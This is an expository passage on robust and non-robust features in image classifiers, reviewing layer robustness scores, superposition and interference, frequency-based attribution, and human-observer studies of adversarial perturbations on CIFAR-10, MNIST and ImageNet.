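Engstrom and colleagues devised a score for layers to explain a puzzle about style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another by matching the outputs of a network's early layers. Style transfer works with VGG, an older design, but fails completely with a standard ResNet. It also works with a robust ResNet, which suggests that robustness helps, but VGG's predictions are not much more robust than a standard ResNet's. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that VGG's early layers might be robust even if its predictions are not.

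If $f(x)$ is the list of numbers that a layer produces for the picture $x$, the score is

$$R(f)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'}\|f(x')-f(x_1)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2\big]}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are random pictures and $x'$ is any picture within a small distance of $x_1$. A score of 0 means that an attacker can't move the layer's output at all. A score of 1 means that an attacker can move it as far as the typical distance between two unrelated pictures, so a higher score means a less robust layer.

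In a comparison of the first four layers of VGG16, AlexNet, a standard ResNet-50 and a robust ResNet-50, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. In style transfer with the style based on a single layer, the robust ResNet gave usable results even with its last layer. VGG and AlexNet worked with early layers but failed with later, less robust ones. A network can therefore become less robust between its first layers and its prediction.

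The score has no cutoff and doesn't use labels. For a single linear feature with weights $a$ and bell-curve values, two random pictures differ by about $1.13\,\sigma_a$ on average, so

$$R\approx\frac{\epsilon\,\|a\|_*}{1.13\,\sigma_a}$$

Apart from the constant, this score is the amount an attack subtracts from usefulness in Goh's formula, but it leaves out usefulness itself. At a budget of 0.1, the useful pixel A from the earlier example scores 0.08 and the useless pixel C scores 0.09. The low-noise pixel, which is as useful as A but has a tenth of A's critical budget, scores 0.79. The score identifies the fragile pixel but hardly distinguishes a robust feature from a useless one.

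### Small patterns that accompany large ones

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon consider two things that non-robust features might respond to. One is artifacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible object. The other is small parts or textures of the object, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which usually appear together with its larger shape. Springer and colleagues call the second possibility entanglement and propose that it is common in standard networks.

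In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to rely on non-robust features and tested them on pictures meant to contain only robust ones. The training pictures were adversarially perturbed and had new labels, either random or shifted by a fixed rule, as in the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. The researchers built the test pictures from randomly chosen ones, using the same matching procedure that produced the robust set.

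If non-robust features came only from unrelated artifacts, the classifiers should do no better than chance on these pictures. The table gives accuracies for CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. The column headings show the l2 training budget of the network that supplied the features.

| Classifier | Ordinary test pictures | Budget 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
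| Robust, trained at 1/2 | 86.5% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| Attacked pictures, random labels | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Attacked pictures, fixed rule | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The classifier trained with random labels scored about twice the chance level, but robust features may have leaked into its training set. Assigning labels by a fixed rule guards against this, but the classifier trained that way scored only 1 to 4 percentage points above chance on pictures from robust networks. Sampling error with 10,000 test pictures is about 0.3 points, so the choice of test pictures probably doesn't explain the excess, although another training run might give a different result.

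The evidence from ImageNet-9, a collection of nine animal classes, is stronger. The classifier trained with the fixed rule reached 21.8% to 24.4% accuracy on pictures from robust networks, where chance is 11.1%.

These results show that the rebuilt pictures contain something that non-robust features can detect, but not that it is a nose or a whisker. If two linear features have weights $a$ and $b$, altering a picture to match $b$ adds a multiple of $b$ to it, which changes $a\cdot x$ by the same multiple of $a\cdot b$. So any two features with overlapping weights would pass the test, whether or not one responds to a part of what the other detects. Crawford and colleagues also found that robust sets still contain non-robust features that a new network can learn.

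The robust classifier, trained at a budget of 1/2, recognised 70.5% of the pictures built from a network trained at 1/4, but only 18.2% of those built from a network trained at 1/16. Features that qualify as robust at a budget of 1/16 are thus largely unusable for a network trained at 1/2. Part of the drop may come from how the pictures were built. Building one from a less robust network takes only a small change to the starting picture, so most of the original content remains visible.

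The standard classifier did best on pictures from networks trained at a budget of only 1/32. Springer and colleagues take this as evidence that different networks share more robust features than non-robust ones. This would help explain why attacks transfer well from slightly robust networks.

### Sorting units by the noise they tolerate

In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) sort the individual units of a layer by how much random noise they can add to each one while the rest of the network can still predict the label. Units that tolerate a lot of noise count as robust and the others as non-robust.

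For each unit $k$ of the last convolutional layer, let $r_k$ be the variance of the added noise divided by the unit's own natural variance. Kim and colleagues choose the noise to minimise

$$L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_k\Big(\frac{1}{r_k}+\ln r_k-1\Big)$$

The first term is the prediction loss with the noise in place. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is smallest when every $r_k$ is 1, meaning the noise in each unit matches that unit's natural variation. A unit is robust if its noise variance exceeds the largest natural variance of any unit in the layer.

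The experiments applied the method to networks adversarially trained at an l-infinity budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. To test the split, they set one group of units to zero and measured how well the other group predicted the label. The groups were chosen on unattacked pictures and kept the same when the pictures were attacked with projected gradient descent. The table gives results for VGG-16.

| Collection | Units in use | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures |
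|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 79.73% | 44.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 99.87% | 99.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 34.82% | 20.64% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | All | 33.98% | 16.13% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust | 83.11% | 77.59% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust | 7.50% | 4.69% |

The robust units are far more accurate than the network they come from, probably because the prediction loss contains the true label, so the choice of units can depend on the answer. Suppose ten units vote on a picture of a cat, four for "cat" and six for "dog". The network answers "dog", but if someone who knows the label keeps only the four units that voted for "cat", it answers "cat". The 99.87% therefore doesn't show that the network contains a fixed set of robust units that could classify new pictures by themselves.

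As $\beta$ rises, fewer units count as robust. The robust units' accuracy first improves and then declines, and in some networks the non-robust units become more accurate than the robust ones once $\beta$ exceeds 5. Each unit's noise level is continuous, and the cutoff divides the units into two classes.

A third experiment suggests that the groups differ in degree, since targeting the robust units was nearly as effective as targeting the non-robust ones. Kim and colleagues designed an attack to also make the loss more sensitive to a chosen group of units. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16's accuracy fell to 27.4% when the attack targeted the non-robust units and to 35.9% when it targeted the robust ones. For a larger network classifying house numbers, the figures were 13.4% and 15.6%.

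A search for pictures that strongly activate the robust and non-robust units found recognisable images for both groups. This contrasts with the claim of Ilyas and colleagues that non-robust features are incomprehensible to people. However, the main experiments used adversarially trained networks, so even the non-robust units came from training that discourages fragile features.

Tolerance to noise inside a network differs from robustness to changes in the picture. A unit that tolerates a lot of noise might still be at risk if a tiny change to the picture moves it a long way, while one that tolerates little might be safe because no small change can move it. The layer score measures how far an attacker can move a layer's output, and the method of Kim and colleagues measures how much movement the rest of the network can tolerate. Neither method measures both of the things that determine a feature's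 robust usefulness, which are how far the feature moves and how well it predicted the label before the change.

### Fine detail and fragility

Other researchers sort a picture's component wave patterns by frequency instead of sorting the network's units. Frequency is low for broad shading and high for fine texture.

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a doctoral thesis on how strongly a network's output can respond to small changes in its input, presents a method called I-ASIDE. It divides pictures into frequency bands and treats the bands as players in a cooperative game, in which the prize is the network's ability to predict the label. The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, then divides the prize among the players. If $v(S)$ is the prize when only the bands in $S$ are present, and there are $n$ bands, band $i$ receives

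$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every order in which the bands could be added, and $S$ contains the bands that come before $i$. Suppose a network is 10% accurate with no bands, 60% with only the low band, 30% with only the high band and 90% with both. The low band adds 50 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 55. The high band adds 20 or 30, so its share is 25. The shares add up to 80 points, the total gain from adding both bands.

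Luo combines the frequency bands' shares of the credit into a spectral robustness score for the whole network and reports that the score correlates with networks' errors on damaged pictures and under adversarial attack. Frequency is therefore useful for comparing networks, but a high-frequency feature may still be robust, because a band's share measures how much the network relies on it, while a critical budget measures how large a change overturns a feature.

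Linear features show why a feature's frequency does not determine its robustness. Splitting a picture into waves preserves Euclidean length, so a wave pattern of length 1 has an l2 dual norm of 1 whether it is broad or fine. Its critical budget is half the distance between the class averages along that pattern. High-frequency patterns tend to be fragile in photographs because photographs contain less of them, as Goh's plot of trucks and frogs showed, but a fine pattern can be robust if it is strong, and a broad one can be fragile if it is faint.

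Suppose every pixel is shifted by 2 brightness steps in one class of CIFAR-sized pictures, and by 2 steps in the opposite direction in the other class. In a second task, one class has a checkerboard pattern whose pixels alternate between 20 steps above and 20 steps below the average, and the other class has the reverse pattern.

| Pattern | Frequency | Critical budget, l-infinity | Critical budget, l2 |
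|---|---|---|---|
| Even tint, 2 steps | Lowest possible | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| Checkerboard, 20 steps | Highest possible | 20/255 | 4.35 |

At the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, the tint is non-robust in both norms and the checkerboard is robust in both.

High-frequency features can also be useful. Hendrycks and Gilmer demonstrated that networks can learn to classify pictures from their high-frequency content alone. Engstrom and colleagues see this as further evidence that networks use predictive features that people find meaningless. The demonstration does not by itself establish the critical budgets of those features.

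### More features than dimensions

Superposition offers an explanation of fragility that depends on how the network arranges its features. A layer with $d$ units has room for $d$ perpendicular directions. If it stores more than $d$ features, some of their directions must overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe the result as follows. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, and the directions have length 1, then reading out feature $j$ gives

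$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

where $h$ is the layer's output. The sum is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary pictures, where most features are inactive, but an attacker can activate many features slightly at the same time.

For example, suppose each number in the input is the strength of one feature, and feature $j$ overlaps by 0.1 with 400 others that don't predict the label. Its readout is then $x_j$ plus a tenth of the sum of the other 400 numbers. The dual norm of these weights is 41 for an l-infinity attacker, 2.24 for an l2 attacker and 1 for an l1 attacker. Without overlap it would be 1 for all three. The overlap therefore divides the feature's critical budget by 41 in l-infinity and by 2.24 in l2, and leaves it unchanged in l1.

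The link between superposition and adversarial examples first appeared in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied small networks that compress a list of numbers and then reconstruct it. The networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples closely tracked the number of features they stored per dimension. The paper drew only cautious conclusions about practical networks, since other good explanations of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

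In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with stronger attacks on networks that compress 100 numbers into 20. They trained 30 networks on data ranging from dense, with every number always present, to sparse, with each number present a tenth of the time. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features per dimension. Vulnerability to attack also rose, except for a dip where networks stored features in opposite pairs, perhaps because each feature then interferes with only one other.

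Changing the sparsity also changes the data being attacked, so Gorton and Lewis trained additional networks adversarially at each level of sparsity. These networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one pair they compared in detail, the average interference in the standard network was about twice that in the robust one. The robust networks were often less vulnerable than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

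### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features chosen from a much longer list, which should be harder when the layer has more features in superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained at l2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt layer outputs more accurately for the more robust networks.

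Gorton and Lewis write that they have no other explanation for this, but one possibility is that a robust network discards so much fine detail that its outputs vary in fewer directions. Such outputs would be easier to rebuild even if the amount of overlap stayed the same.

In the last of the four main stages, an average of 126 autoencoder features were active on ordinary pictures, 128 after a one-step attack and 351 after a stronger attack with many steps. In the first convolutional layer, the figures were 36, 46 and 40. We would expect the jump to 351 if attacks activate many interfering features. But the autoencoder was built for ordinary outputs, and it might need many features to describe any unusual one. Comparing attacks with random changes that move the layer's output equally far would help separate the two explanations.

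Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues (2025) use the entropy of autoencoder features (a measure of how evenly activity spreads over them) to estimate how many units a layer would need to store its features without interference. Adversarial training raised this number while improving robustness on simple tasks with plenty of capacity, but lowered it on complex tasks or in small networks. ImageNet's thousand classes are a demanding task for a ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis's findings may be compatible with this result.

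### Whether the feature or its storage is fragile

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they can change how a network stores features without changing the features themselves. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the label is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress the evidence into fewer numbers than there are classes.

A small example with four classes and two stored numbers shows the effect. The first number is the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and the second is the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4. The network predicts class 1 if the first number is large and positive, and class 3 if it is large and negative. It predicts classes 2 and 4 from the second number in the same way. An attacker may change each input by 0.1.

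| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | First stored number | Second stored number | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | Class 1 |
| After the attack | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Class 2 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence after the attack, so a network that stored all four numbers separately would still be right. The compressed network is wrong because the attacker also changed the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which share its two stored numbers.

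In general, the best l2 attack from class $s$ to class $t$ changes each input in proportion to $v\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, where $v$ is the direction in which the network stores that input and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the weights that read out the two classes. Attacks found by gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the network stored as many numbers as there were classes, all 1,000 attack attempts at each tested budget failed, so the way the network stores inputs accounts for all of the vulnerability in this task.

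Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same structure in vision transformers. They added a narrow layer before the final classification layer and used the final layer's weights to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights made the outputs vary in fewer directions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

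Part of this correlation comes from geometry. If an attack moves the narrow layer's output by $\Delta h$, the score of class $c$ changes by $w_c\cdot\Delta h$. The prediction is $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. Any movement that favours the target over the original class points partly along $w_t-w_s$, so with only two dimensions the score changes will tend to agree with the prediction whether or not overlap made the attack easier. The correlation describes the form of successful attacks and doesn't measure how small a budget they need. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

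One argument is that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it interferes with others. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* argues for the opposite causal order, in which adversarial training drops non-robust features and superposition falls because fewer features remain. Its main evidence is an artificial dataset on which adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak inputs and kept the 30 strong ones.

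An earlier experiment in the same paper fits this account less well. All 100 inputs followed the same distribution, so none was more fragile than another before the network stored it. Adversarial training still dropped more of them than standard training at each of four sparsity levels, though these levels were chosen because it consistently did so there. The paper attributes the difference to distinct classes of features, but these data contain no such classes. The dropped features had more harmful interference than the kept ones, which suggests that they were dropped because of how the network stored them. However, the published formula for interference, taken literally, compares the network's 20 units instead of its 100 features.

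The way a network stores features can't explain all of its vulnerability, because some limits come from the data. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, an l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can make the weak numbers look like those of the other class. A network can't recover what the attack has removed from the input, however it stores the features. More generally, the critical budget of a linear feature can't exceed half the distance between the class averages, and overlap with other features can only lower it from that limit.

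Networks can also learn from pictures altered to attack networks of a different design, which would be surprising if every network had its own accidental pattern of interference. The task of Stevinson and colleagues suggests how networks could share interference. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way and 98% transferred. Attacks can therefore transfer even if the vulnerability comes from how networks store features, as long as the data determine the arrangement. Nakkiran's attacks, which fool one network but contain nothing other networks can learn from, would then exploit interference peculiar to that network.

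Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as the whole function from the picture to a number in the network, including any interference from other patterns. This definition doesn't distinguish fragility inherent in a pattern from fragility caused by how the network stores it. If two networks detect the same ears but one mixes in traces of 400 other patterns, they compute two different features, and at a given budget one may be robust and the other non-robust. Dividing the critical budget of a network's own ear detector by that of the most robust ear detector anyone can build would show how much of the fragility comes from storage.

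## Studies with human observers

Researchers usually justify a small budget by saying that people don't notice the changes it allows. If people's judgements pointed to one norm and one budget, the line between robust and non-robust features would no longer depend on an arbitrary choice. But the results of experiments with people vary with the task, the images and the network used to generate the attack.

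### Small changes that shift people's choices

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested l-infinity budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps out of 255. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as "cat". The researchers computed the alterations using a group of six accurate ImageNet networks. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how far people's choices departed from 50% in the direction the networks predicted, averaged over the four budgets.

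| The two versions of the photograph | Participants | Shift in people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| One altered to look more like its true class, one to look less like it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| One altered towards another class, one with the mirror image of that alteration | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Altered towards two different wrong classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Even a budget of 2 had a small but reliable effect in all three experiments. With alterations towards two wrong classes, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials at this budget, while a network that the researchers had not used to compute the alterations made it on 85.3%. Someone who guessed whenever they couldn't tell the difference would need to tell it on 4% of trials to score 52%, and on about 71% to score 85.3%.

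The third experiment is the most convincing. In the first, participants might have picked the sharper picture, and in the second, the more visibly distorted one, although a control experiment indicated that they didn't. In the third, participants answered two questions about the same pairs, such as which picture looked more like a sheep and which looked more like a chair. Their answers changed with the question, so the alterations must have carried some information about the class.

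Earlier results conflicted. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out how a network will label an adversarial picture, including pictures with only about 2% of their pixels changed, and found agreement between people and networks. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of pictures and of possible answers. They attribute much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Participants in the 2023 experiments couldn't guess from the photograph, since both versions showed the same one, but they might have guessed from a superficial feature of the alteration, such as a texture resembling fur.

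The effect grew with the budget, and the experiments found no level below which people are unaffected. When people had to name the class of a single altered picture, they seemed to cope well with all four budgets, making relatively few errors even at 16/255. The usual budget of 8/255 therefore lies between two limits: a budget would have to be below 2/255 to never influence a choice, but could be 16/255 or more and still rarely change the class people name.

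Viewing time also matters. In a separate experiment, 38 people saw pictures with alterations of up to 32 steps for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between the true class and the attack's target class. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the researchers had turned the same alterations upside down. With unlimited time, a new group telling cats from dogs still made slightly more errors on the attacked pictures (13.5% against 8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that alterations this large may simply hide important parts of the picture.

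### Changes within the budget that alter the class

A change within the perturbation budget can also turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such changes to MNIST digits. For each digit, their program found the most similar training picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

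Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Alteration | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by program | 21% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by program | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

A budget of 0.3 is common for MNIST, and Tramèr and Boneh used it in their experiments with several norms. The percentages of digits altered are lower bounds, because a better search might find changes that alter more of them.

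A network whose output stays the same under every change within such a budget will make mistakes that the usual measure counts as successes. One network was proven to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any l-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by program at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its label matched theirs 12% of the time.

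Training with a smaller budget doesn't fully avoid the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 were more likely than a standard network to miss a change of digit. The alterations in the test were much larger than 0.1, so these networks had become insensitive to changes well beyond their training budget.

For photographs, the researchers give examples but no experiment with people. In one example, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an l2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length left the bird clearly recognisable. An l2 budget of 19 therefore allows both changes, although a classifier should respond to the first and ignore the second. The largest budget that Salman and colleagues used for ImageNet was much smaller, at 5. At a budget of 3, an attacker who has to change each colour value by 0.3 on average can repaint only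 about 33 pixels, a patch smaller than 6 by 6. At the usual budgets, an attacker can therefore replace an object only if it is tiny or already resembles its replacement.

### People and networks on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures

CIFAR-10 pictures are small enough for the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255 to make a visible difference. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a very robust network with AutoAttack at this budget. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team then classified the attacked versions of those 2,629 pictures, followed by the unattacked versions.

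If people got all of the other 7,371 pictures right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. This implies that they were right on about 64% of the pictures that had fooled the network.

The attack didn't cause all of the team members' errors. Their accuracy on the attacked pictures was about 25% lower than on the unattacked versions, which implies that they also got more than a tenth of the unattacked versions wrong. On this estimate, the attack accounts for roughly 6 of the 9.5 percentage points that people lost. The estimate rests on only three people, who may have found the unattacked versions easier because they had already seen the attacked ones. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

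The researchers judged 727 of the attacked pictures to be invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. They accepted a picture if one person recognised the class with high confidence, or if at least two of four classifiers (the three people and the language model GPT-4) got it right. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack seems to have produced a recognisable object of another class. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

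That network still ranks first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, as of April 2026. The network with the highest figure in Bunzel's comparison, 75.28%, ranks second because a different attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 74.97% under AutoAttack, which would be the best result if other attacks do not lower it. The best networks are therefore about 16 percentage points below the estimate for people.

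Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas to how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount and quality of training data. The formulas predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, close to the human estimate. This agreement is suggestive, but the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data. By their calculation, matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than training their best network took.

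These results differ from those of Veerabadran and colleagues, whose participants rarely misnamed a picture even at 16/255. This may be because their pictures were larger, at 256 by 256 pixels, and their attacks did not come from a network trained to be robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks fool people more easily if they are computed on a robust network. We would expect this if robust networks rely more on the features that people use. The evidence also implies that the size of a change, even in a fixed norm, doesn't determine how it affects what people see.

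### When a feature is right to change

Robust usefulness measures how well a feature's value after an attack agrees with the original label. If the attack changes what the picture shows, a feature that correctly follows the change therefore scores lower.

Human judgement itself can serve as the feature. In a task with two equally common classes, let $f(x)$ be +1 or −1 according to the class that people see in the picture, and suppose they always see the right class in unchanged pictures. If an attacker can make people see the other class in a share $p$ of the pictures, the product of feature and label becomes −1 for these pictures and stays +1 for the rest, so

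$$\text{robust usefulness}=(1-p)-p=1-2p$$

With the 26% of digits altered by hand at a budget of 0.3, this would be 0.48. With the 88% at 0.4, it would be −0.76, and human judgement would count as a non-robust feature. MNIST has ten classes, so these values only illustrate the effect. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 727 invalid pictures are about 7% of the test set, which gives 0.85. At that budget, the invalid pictures lower the measured value, but not nearly enough to make such a feature count as non-robust.

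The opposite error is also possible, because a feature can be robust at a budget where it ought to change. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust and illustrate them with an artificial task in which each input has two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true class. The second is 1 or −1 and has almost no connection with the class in general. In the collected data, however, it usually has the right sign (for example, 95% of the time) because the people who assembled the data left out unusual cases.

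| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at 0.4 | at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number, defines the class | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Second number, predicts the class only in these data | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

At a budget of 0.6, the first number is non-robust and the second, a spurious feature, is robust. The researchers give a similar example from MNIST, where the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and remains so under l-infinity changes of 0.4. It is presumably a poor sign in handwriting more generally, because some people write with thick strokes and others with thin ones.

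They recommend training on images varied in ways that shouldn't affect the class. When they added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training on MNIST, the networks' labels matched people's more often on the altered digits, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than a standard network.

### Other changes and other distances

Gilmer and Hendrycks raised the broader objection in 2019 that small-norm changes are only a few of those a classifier will meet, and that protecting against them can make others more harmful. They pointed out that adversarial training had lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. A feature may be robust at a stated norm and budget and still fail in fog, because fog changes a picture by far more than the budget.

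Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such norms cover a very small part of the changes that matter, but replied that their concern was alignment with human perception. They said they only needed to show that networks rely on patterns people can't perceive, and that finding more kinds of such patterns would strengthen their case. This reply soundly defends the claim that these patterns exist. But if the aim is alignment with human perception, a norm that assigns the same size to a pineapple and faint noise is a poor way to decide which features are robust.

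Replacing the norm with a distance based on human perception would move some features from one class to another. In the earlier example, the faint even tint and the strong checkerboard have l2 critical budgets of 0.43 and 4.35, so only the checkerboard is robust at a budget of 0.5. If people were twice as sensitive to the tint as l2 distance implies, and only a tenth as sensitive to the checkerboard, the perceptual critical budgets would be 0.87 and 0.43, and only the tint would be robust at a budget of 0.5.

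However, we cannot expect a perfect distance of this kind, because constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Anyone with such a distance and a labelled example of each class could classify a new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

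Perfect alignment in this sense would also make the definition of a robust feature too strict. If the budget for each picture allowed every change that preserves its class, an attacker could replace any cat with any other cat. With two equally common classes, robust usefulness would be half the difference between the feature's lowest value in class +1 and its highest value in class −1, so it would be positive only for features that separate the classes perfectly on their own. Pointed ears would be a non-robust feature of cats, because the attacker could substitute a cat whose ears are out of sight. A perceptual distance that keeps such features robust has to measure how visible a change is, as well as whether it alters the class.
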